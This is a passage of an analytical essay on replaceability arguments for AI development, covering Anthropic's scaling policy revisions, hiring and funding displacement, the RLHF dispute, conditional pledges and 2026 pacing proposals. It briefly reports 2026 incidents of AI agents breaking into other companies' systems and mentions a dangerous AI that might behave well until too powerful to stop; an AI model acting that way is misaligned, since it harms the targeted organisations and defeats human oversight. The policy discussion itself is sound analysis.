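| How hard safety is | Risk if a rival is first | Risk if the newcomer is first | Entry does net good if an extra year cuts the risk by less than |
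|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% | 0.45 points |
| Intermediate | 20% | 10% | 4.5 points |
| Nearly impossible | 90% | 88% | 0.9 points |

The case for a careful newcomer is strongest in the middle row, where care makes a large difference. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei must believe good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, since nothing else would justify the strategy. Anthropic has said that in the pessimistic scenario its role would be to provide evidence of the danger and raise the alarm, and that it should act as though it might be in that scenario unless it has enough evidence to rule it out.

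All these figures assume that only the first laboratory to build the system matters, so a careful laboratory that comes first displaces a careless one. If every laboratory that builds the system adds its own danger, a careful newcomer raises the total risk. Nine laboratories with an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe produce a joint risk of 86.6%, and a tenth with a 10% chance raises it to 87.9%. But if the newcomer's example cut each rival's chance from 20% to 19%, the reduction would slightly outweigh the risk it adds. A laboratory in a crowded field may therefore do much more good or harm through its influence on rivals than through its own care, which is a point in favour of Amodei's definition of the race to the top. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team makes all the others less careful.

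A company that relies on this argument should therefore estimate how much safer its work is than the work it displaces, how much safer it has made its rivals, and how much its competition has sped up development. Carlsmith's point about what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing can also help Anthropic's case, since researchers who would have sped up OpenAI by the same amount don't add to the overall pace by working at Anthropic. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the years since his group left OpenAI had been "almost a side-by-side experiment" in doing things two ways. But the two companies compete with and copy each other, and nobody can observe a world without Anthropic.

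### What spread, and what sped up

The best evidence that safety practices spread is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stricter precautions as the company's models became more dangerous. Amodei says the other companies followed within a few months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In September 2026 Anthropic also promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI then promised the same.

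But a company can copy a document without becoming safer. Mowshowitz praised the laboratories' promise to give evaluators full access, but he says they are giving only partial access, partly to protect trade secrets. If governments or other companies would soon have come up with similar frameworks, Anthropic deserves credit only for the months it saved. Amodei says that Anthropic sometimes follows when a rival does something better.

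New laboratories also seem to have increased competition. Anthropic has written that members of its founding team worked out scaling laws in 2019, showing that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. These results gave every laboratory a reason to spend more. Some readers of the OpenAI founders' emails think OpenAI made the race much more intense, and one says the founders would have done less harm by refusing to hasten AI. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that pausing was "just not possible", partly because trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against even small restraints. Each successful laboratory presumably adds investors who would resist a slowdown.

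The launch of ChatGPT is evidence for both sides. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed Claude's release by roughly six months, partly because it was not sure it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards and started the race anyway. So Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, as the replaceability argument would predict. But OpenAI was itself founded as a safer alternative to Google, and some of the people who later held Claude back had helped to build OpenAI's technology. If OpenAI had been as cautious as Anthropic, the two might have delayed the race for longer, though how much longer depends on Google, which had its own models.

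None of this evidence measures both effects on the same scale. The evidence for improved safety consists of counts of safety frameworks and a few accounts of recruitment, while the evidence for more competition consists of a launch date and large sums of money. The evidence for more competition seems harder to dismiss, since building frontier models necessarily advances them, whereas a safety framework reduces risk only if the company follows it when doing so is expensive.

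### A pause that depends on having a lead

Under its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In March 2025 Amodei said that, "fingers crossed", the company's commitments had held up pretty well. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on several developers, and if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said more bluntly that the company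 felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields.

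- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

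If a rival introduces a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

The policy contained a narrower form of the replaceability argument from the start. Williams and Freund trace a clause that, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended the clause to any competitor about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before 2026, Anthropic started from strict precautions and could relax them if others did not match them. It now starts from weaker precautions and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

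That change of starting point matters because two companies that each promise to match the other are in an assurance game, in which they keep whichever standard they both start with, strict or lax.

The rule about leads has a similar problem. A company that is three months ahead can delay for less than three months before it loses the lead that obliged it to delay. If every laboratory adopted the rule and the race were close, none would have a significant lead, so none would delay, even though that is when competition gives them the strongest reason to cut corners. In the general form of the argument, Anthropic also says that others would set the pace, but it gives no estimate of how much slower they would go without Anthropic's models to learn from, and whether a pause would make the world less safe depends on that.

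Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. He concedes, though, that readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. He also argues that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

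Critics treat the change mainly as a question of trust. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Readers of the piece on the forum LessWrong discussed the reaction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, who said he had never believed in the policy and had been right to call it empty. One reader asked where he had called it empty beforehand.

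Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They think a real pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. They also worry that companies which copied the original policy will now copy its weakening, which would help to undo the safeguards it had spread. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and would rather it state its limits honestly than make a promise it would not keep.

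They also welcome the reports that Anthropic must now publish every three to six months, which assess both the overall risk and the risk that its own models add. If the company goes ahead partly because its own share of the risk is small, its board and an oversight trust must approve the report. This at least puts the replaceability argument in writing, which most companies that use it have not done. But ten companies could each accurately report that they add only a small risk, even when the combined risk is large. Anthropic also largely judges its own conduct, because independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

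Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulators' help. If each is waiting for the other, the circularity objection describes part of the problem. Williams and Freund conclude that a company that blames collective action problems for its choices should push harder for rules that bind everyone. In February they thought Anthropic was pushing less than its own reasoning called for. By November Amodei was proposing legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI development.

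## Researchers, funders and career advisers

A company that says others would build AI anyway can point to rivals of its own size. Researchers, donors and investors make the same argument about much smaller contributions. Their case looks stronger, since one person among thousands rarely changes the outcome. It is also easier to examine, because hiring is a market where people replace one another.

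### Who fills the post

The engineer who was first choice among two hundred applicants set the company back only about a week by declining. Suppose instead that the company needs three months to fill the post, that the runner-up gets 90% as much done, and that the engineer would have stayed three years. The company then loses three months of her work while the post is empty and the equivalent of another 3.3 months over the remaining 33. That is 17.5% of what she would have contributed, and the runner-up makes up the other 82.5%.

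This reasoning leaves out what the runner-up would have done otherwise. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on using their careers to do good, called it the Simple Analysis in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). He objected that replacements come in chains, which he named the Iteration Effect. Whoever takes the engineer's post leaves or turns down another one, which somebody else then fills. If the chain runs through four AI companies before it reaches someone from outside the field, and each company takes three months to hire, her refusal leaves posts in the field empty for a total of a year. The company she turned down has a vacancy for only the first three months. If the runner-up would otherwise have gone into insurance, the next vacancy is outside AI.

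Economists ask how much one more applicant raises total employment, without tracing the chain of replacements. Kuhn applies their standard model in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. An extra applicant adds e_d/(e_s + e_d) of a job, where e_d measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay and e_s how strongly the number of willing workers does. The remainder is absorption. The applicant adds three-quarters of a job if employers respond three times as strongly as workers, and a quarter if workers respond three times as strongly as employers. Todd, commenting on Kuhn's essay, put the usual figure between 0.2 and 0.8.

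Kuhn also describes firms that hire everyone who clears a certain bar, so a new recruit displaces nobody and absorption is zero. Another commenter replied that firms raise the bar as more people enter the sector and lower it as people leave, which brings the result back towards the ordinary model. AI companies may be close to Kuhn's case for now, since their very high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of people.

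Applicants tend to treat being the first choice as a reason to take a job. That is normally right, but if the job does harm, being the first choice is a reason to refuse, because they would probably do the harmful work better than the runner-up.

### What 80,000 Hours advised

80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started in 2012. In *The replaceability effect*, the first part of a series on unethical industries, Sebastian Farquhar supposed that investment banking does harm and asked whether someone could become a banker in order to give half the salary away. He answered that plenty of other people want the job, so the harm of taking it is smaller than it looks, and whoever took it instead would probably give very little to charity. He also dismissed the worry that taking the job would lead other people to think the industry is fine, because he thought only "a particularly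 messianic figure" would have that much influence.

80,000 Hours apologised in July 2015, in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. It admitted that it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job is typically near zero, and that it had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It now stressed that if someone's true effect is half the apparent one, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". It added that most moral theories that don't judge acts only by results forbid shooting a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him. The mistake may also have turned some people away from very useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours, because they thought somebody else would do them just as well.

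In June 2023, in *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, 80,000 Hours called broadly advancing AI capabilities "probably harmful", though it thought many such roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm. The article did not discuss replaceability. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours substantially revised it as *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*. Koehler (2024) explained that events in the intervening year had made the organisation more concerned about working for these companies.

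The revision responds to the argument that AI companies have so many applicants that one more recruit makes no difference. 80,000 Hours replies that the person offered a job is probably better at it than the next in line, that talent seems to be a bottleneck for these companies, and that replacement is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight. It also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even if someone else would do it. It advises against jobs whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, but allows exceptions, such as jobs at an unusually responsible company.

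The organisation has also changed its mind about signals. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* warns that taking such a job makes it more acceptable for others to do the same, especially if the choice is unusual or the person has a large audience.

The difficulty of modeling absorption doesn't justify assuming that it is either zero or complete. Todd's range is a more useful default. It would leave an engineer answerable for between a fifth and four-fifths of the work she does.

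### The dispute over human feedback

Safety researchers face a harder version of the question, because the same piece of work can make an AI system both safer and easier to sell. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that would get high ratings. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He intended it as a first step towards harder methods, such as using AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone. OpenAI later used the technique to train ChatGPT.

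Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended this research against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He thought human feedback had so far mattered little to companies' profits, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. As it came to matter more, it also became more certain that someone else would have developed it. He added that safety researchers were a small part of the field and not trying to speed it up, so any progress they caused by accident should be a small part of the total. He made a "wild" guess that he had been among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped it up by a few tenths of a percent, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

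The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But at 0.3% each, about 330 people like him would account for all the progress, and each could say that he had shortened the timeline by only a few days. Christiano himself says it would be wrong to dismiss his share as unimportant. In the hypothetical example used earlier, a researcher who speeds up progress by nine hours adds 80,000 expected deaths, so three days would add 640,000. A defence of the work therefore needs to show benefits on a similar scale.

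In the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader disputed the facts, arguing that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment. The reader gave human feedback most of the credit because it was the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. In the meantime, the only other laboratory to build its own system for human feedback was Anthropic, much of whose staff came from OpenAI. The reader also remembered the researchers arguing, before ChatGPT, that the work would probably not happen without them, and anyone who argued that cannot easily say now that it was bound to happen.

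Christiano answered that he had never thought nobody else would do it. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good the underlying models had become. He estimated that its release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the reader estimated eight to sixteen. The reader later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in public and which Microsoft had apparently trained without human feedback. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, and the case doesn't settle much.

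A reader raised a different objection, which applies far beyond this dispute. If others would have developed human feedback anyway, the reader argued, its safety benefits would have come anyway too, and Christiano's work was neutral at best. Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters."

He is right, but his reply gives up much of the defence that replaceability was supposed to provide. If his team brought human feedback forward by a year, safety researchers and chatbot sellers both got a year's head start. If a rival would otherwise have managed it three months later, both head starts shrink to three months. Replaceability reduces the harm and the benefit together, so it can make a bad project less bad but can't make it good. The defence has to show that the head start helped safety more than it helped sales. Christiano argues this separately, saying that researchers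 could not study the harder problems without building the basic method, and that some of the progress held back in those years would have returned later as a sudden catch-up.

### Accidents that never happen

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that safety work may raise the risk of extinction by helping to advance the systems that could cause it. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, distinguish two ideas here. The first is that methods for making AI behave well, such as human feedback, also make it profitable. The second, which Cappelen and his colleagues develop, is that safety work prevents accidents that might frighten the public into banning dangerous research.

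Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let serious accidents happen for the sake of a ban that might never come. They add that companies could explain an accident away as a fixable fault, and that a truly dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, in which case there would be no warning.

The replaceability argument is unusually strong against the philosophers' own version. Companies want to avoid embarrassing accidents whether or not their staff worry about extinction, so if safety researchers refused to prevent them, product teams would probably do most of that work. The accidents of 2026 also suggest that safety work has not eliminated warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing safety research for years, but in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed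 break-ins by its own models. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported in September that such evidence was part of the reason the heads of rival laboratories had begun to call for a slowdown.

### Money that takes the place of other money

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million, more than a fifth of all the donations the non-profit raised. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, also joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI then depended on a few donors, so it is doubtful that somebody else would have supplied the money on the same terms.

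A funder could defend such a grant by saying that the money made little difference to OpenAI's speed, because others would have given it, or that it bought influence over how carefully OpenAI worked. But a stronger case for influence weakens the first defence, unless OpenAI mainly wanted the funder's reputation or advice. A laboratory has most reason to give a donor a board seat when the money is hard to find elsewhere, and such money probably speeds the laboratory up.

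Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has invested in Anthropic, has reasoned that his investment displaces money from people who care less about safety. This can be true when a company has more investment offers than it wants to accept. His stake then leaves the company's budget unchanged and gives him votes that would otherwise have gone to someone less concerned about safety.

Todd's Iteration Effect applies to money as well as to people. If a laboratory wants $100 million and a cautious investor supplies $25 million that a careless one had offered, the laboratory raises the same amount, but the careless investor still has $25 million. If he puts it into a rival laboratory, the two laboratories together have $25 million more than if the cautious investor had stayed out. Displacement slows AI development only if the displaced money leaves AI, and investors keen on one AI company seem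 quite likely to try another. An early investor may also attract others, in which case his money adds to the total from the start.

### Choosing for a group

80,000 Hours recognised the aggregation problem as early as July 2012. In *Collective Action*, Farquhar imagined altruistic graduates who each correctly judge that joining a harmful industry and donating the salary does more good than harm, but who all agree that it would be better if none of them joined. He replied that real graduates do not all choose at once, and each can see how many have already joined. As the numbers rise, a newcomer is more likely to displace another donor and so does less good, until joining is no longer worthwhile. He added that 80,000 Hours could help by keeping count. When people asked what would happen if everyone took the advice, he gave a similar defence in *Universalisability*, arguing that the advice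 would change if the world did.

This works if each newcomer does less good than the last, as Farquhar assumed of bankers. It can fail when the early recruits do the most harm. In a constructed example, an adviser has a hundred clients who could join AI companies. Each one who joins does 2 units of good by making the work safer. The companies could find substitutes for most of them but not all, so each of the first thirty to join does 5 units of harm by speeding AI up, and each one after that does only 1.

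| Clients who join | Good | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 150 | −90 |
| 50 | 100 | 170 | −70 |
| 100 | 200 | 220 | −20 |

With fifty already inside, the next client does 2 units of good and 1 of harm, so she should join, and so should the forty-nine after her. Once all hundred have joined, none of them would improve matters by leaving alone. An adviser who looks only at how many are already inside will therefore lead them all to the bottom row, while one who compares the rows will tell them all to stay out. Persuading half of them to leave would make things worse. Sterri and Skjelbred judge strategies by imagining the AI safety community as something close to a single agent that follows the strategy, which they call idealised. The idealisation matters here because the worst result comes when only some clients follow the advice.

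An adviser, unlike a client, can move people from one row to another. The adviser's effect is still marginal in the ordinary sense, because it is the difference that one actor's choice makes. But the choice is whether to publish the advice, and its effect is the joint effect of everyone who follows it. An anonymous contributor whom 80,000 Hours quotes in a footnote to its 2024 advice comes close to saying this. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds a six-thousandth to the field, which the contributor thought small beside the benefits to safety. The contributor added that the argument does not cover big actors such as major laboratories and funders. Advisers surely belong on that list, since the field grows by 5% if three hundred readers act on the same reasoning. 80,000 Hours says it is wary of the argument but will not call it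 always wrong.

An adviser's effect should be discounted separately for replaceability, because some of the three hundred would have joined without reading anything. Critics think the remaining effect is large. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post, objects that 80,000 Hours includes jobs at AI laboratories on its job board, some of which look like lobbying or engineering support. The organisation's staff have answered that they do not list jobs at the leading companies if the work advances capabilities.

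A large funder's decisions affect even more people. 80,000 Hours says Coefficient Giving is its largest funder, so the funder behind the OpenAI grant also pays for much of the advice on whether to work at OpenAI. Each person the funder supports can truthfully say that their own effect on the speed of AI is tiny, but the funder can't say the same of itself, because it chooses how many such people there are and what kind of work they do.

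### Leaving in public

Jon Benton resigned from Anthropic around the start of September 2026, warning that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon, a scientist there, resigned about a week later. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". On 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him.

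TechRadar presents the executives' statements as following Coxon's resignation, and Business Standard calls the resignation "the latest trigger" of the debate. The order of events is weak evidence that one caused the other. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown, and Musk had called for rivals to review one another's models. OpenAI said in August that it had temporarily slowed its scaling, and on 6 September its chief scientist wrote that the industry might have to coordinate to slow down. Amodei's essay gave other reasons, and its three-part plan probably took him more than a few days. The resignations gave journalists someone to write about and quote, and they may have affected the timing, but nobody outside these companies can confidently say more than that. Donald Trump and the Chinese government rejected the calls to slow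 down despite Coxon's most direct warning.

Still, the episode counts against Farquhar's remark about messianic figures. Coxon was not famous, but he worked at the company he was warning about and he left it, which made the warning news. Anthropic can hire someone else to do his research, and that person's work may fully make up for the loss, but an insider's public refusal is much harder to replace. Resigning publicly therefore has an effect that quietly refusing at the application stage does not.

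Resigning from an AI company can have different effects. Amodei's group left OpenAI partly over safety, but it then founded Anthropic, which added a competitor. In spring 2024 several senior safety staff left OpenAI, reportedly because it had not given their team the computing power it had promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours thinks resigning over a company's conduct often makes no difference or backfires.

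When the most worried employees resign, the company fills their posts with people who worry less, and the remaining staff hear fewer objections. A hundred employees leaving together would be hard to ignore, but if they left one at a time over several years, the company could replace each of them, and reporters might lose interest by the tenth resignation.

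## Restraint on condition that others restrain themselves

If a hundred employees would leave an AI company together but not alone, each of them has a reason to wait for the others. To avoid this, they could each sign a promise to resign on a given date if at least eighty colleagues sign too. If only thirty do, nobody resigns. This is an assurance contract, in which pledges take effect only once enough people have joined. Crowdfunding sites work the same way when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

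Companies and governments could use assurance contracts to slow AI down, and anyone who makes the replaceability argument should, to be consistent, support them. A developer who builds AI only because others would build it anyway should prefer that everyone hold back. An assurance contract offers a way to do that, and if the others refuse to sign, the developer loses almost nothing and can carry on as before.

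A developer might still have good reasons to decline an agreement, such as terms that put a few governments in control of AI or leave out an important rival. But a developer who would reject a fair, enforceable agreement that covered everyone is not building only because others are. Amodei is partly in this position, since two of his three objections to a pause have nothing to do with rivals. He also says that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do either, so it is hard to reconcile with the company's reason for dropping its earlier pledge to pause.

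### How a conditional pledge changes the game

In the earlier assurance game between two laboratories, each got 4 if both held back and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it got 3 and the other got 1. Each would hold back only if it was more than 50% sure that the other would too. Suppose they can instead sign a contract that takes effect only if both sign. A laboratory that signs gets 4 if the other signs, and 2 if the other doesn't, because the contract lapses and both race. A laboratory that refuses gets 2 either way. So signing never leaves a laboratory worse off than refusing, however little it trusts its rival.

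The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma, but there a laboratory that cheats once the contract is in force gets 5, the payoff for racing alone, instead of 4. If the other laboratory catches it in time and goes back to racing, the cheat gets only 2, so cheating is worse than complying if the chance of being caught is above one third. In the assurance game nobody gains by cheating, but each side still has to be more than 50% sure that the other is complying. Inspections therefore deter cheating in the prisoner's dilemma and reassure honest signatories in the assurance game.

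With more laboratories, the contract must specify how many have to sign before it takes effect. If each of ten laboratories independently has a 90% chance of signing, a contract that needs all ten takes effect only 35% of the time, and one that needs eight takes effect 93% of the time. But the lower threshold may leave two laboratories outside. In the first-arrival model, if eight laboratories stop, the average wait for the dangerous capability rises from 2 years to 10 if the other two continue at the same pace. It rises to only 3.3 years if they take over half of the work that the eight gave up, and not at all if they take over all of it. A lower threshold also tempts each laboratory not to sign, in the hope of being one of the two left outside.

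Treaties face the same choice. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, and it came into force on schedule in 1989. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by 44 named countries, several of which have not done so, so it has never come into force.

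In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed an improved version, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises to pay everyone who signed if too few people join. Signing is then better than refusing even for someone who expects the contract to fail.

A conditional pledge is weak because a company can promise to stop once every rival does while fully expecting that one of them won't. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic's first offer to slow down, in June 2026, was "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." Such a pledge is more credible if the company names a threshold that rivals could realistically reach, accepts inspection, and works to get them to join.

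### The record before 2026

OpenAI made an early conditional promise in its April 2018 Charter, which said that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

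This commitment goes further than a promise to slow down, because OpenAI would leave the race. It would also make second place less painful, which makes teams more careful in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival has acceptable values and is close enough. Several laboratories were founded by people who distrusted the existing ones, so it is hard to imagine any of them certifying a competitor. In December 2026 OpenAI was still competing with all of them.

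In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July. Amodei now says a pause made little sense at the time because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares it to doing human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

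If the trouble is that no company can risk slowing down alone, companies should welcome rules that bind all of them. Sam Altman seemed to do so in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety rules. Two years later, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's would be, he said it would be "disastrous".

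In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and submit to audits. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He vetoed it that September. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a milder law, SB 53, which the governor signed.

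OpenAI's objection has some merit, since complying with fifty sets of state rules would be a burden. But SB 1047 would have covered any developer doing business in California, which in practice meant every large American rival. Neither bill limited the pace of development, so opposing them was not the same as refusing joint restraint. Still, a company that could not support a joint duty to write safety plans would probably not have supported a joint duty to slow down.

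### What the laboratories proposed in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. It said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

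The statement does not commit its signatories to anything, even conditionally. Its value is that signatories can learn each other's views. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because it helps to create "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows that the others see a possible need for coordination, and knows that the others know it too. That could be enough to end a race if the race is an assurance game, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

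Pacing is a more modest aim than the pause proposed in 2023. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a moving car and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to it.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators access, and it was the only one Anthropic took without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Starting with evaluators is sensible because, if they can see inside a company, they can report whether it is keeping a later pledge to slow down.

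On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that such a pledge might measure perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can use them to see where it stands. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

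On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan within a few hours. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with five parts:

- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and the government could block its release or its training.
- Embedded evaluators would be compulsory.
- Companies would have to wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
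- The law would pace the frontier, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable or by stopping them at certain levels of capability until their safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second method.

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to put safeguards in place before crossing each threshold. OpenAI also reports in the post that it paused work on its most capable models in September, which hurt it competitively. The pause followed an incident and did not depend on a promise from any rival, so a leading company can stop alone, at least for a while.

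As UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out, the plans differ most over enforcement. Amodei relies on Congress, a regulator and licensed auditors. OpenAI wants the whole industry to agree on common rules, because a careful company would otherwise lose out to careless ones. It doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke those rules, though by the reasoning in its own post, the plan needs to cover that case.

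### Six weeks, or two to three days

Beyond its proposal, Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

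In the model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the research continues. Lifland (2026), who reports the figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is a slight underestimate. Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will make up some of the delay, but not all of it.

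Six weeks of restraint shrink to two or three days because research continues during the delay, and this would happen even if no rival changed its behaviour. The 94% reduction is therefore not evidence of replaceability, since it doesn't measure how much of the work rivals took over. Any takeover by rivals would reduce the remaining effect further. If they took over 80% of whatever was left, two and a half days would become half a day.

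The distinction also matters for agreements between laboratories. If every laboratory in the world delayed pretraining by six weeks and carried on with everything else, no rivals would be left to make up for the delay, but the laboratories would presumably still be set back by only days. An agreement to limit one input works poorly if its signatories can shift their effort to others. For the same reason, the estimate doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic stopped all its research.

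The delay may still hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Anthropic can lose customers by releasing a flagship model late, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. The world benefits mostly from the security and alignment work that those six weeks allow.

Waiting periods do better in the same model, because they delay the use of new AI models to build newer ones. The table gives median delays.

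| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which also uses the AI Futures model, so the agreement between the columns is not independent confirmation. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. For the longer period, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies might avoid it by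 improving their models in small steps.

In September Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". On these numbers, neither a 14-day nor a 60-day wait would gain that much. Each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days in a 14-day wait and about 2.1 days in a 60-day wait, so a year's delay would need a wait of six months or more. Amodei's proposal would let the regulator lengthen the wait substantially.

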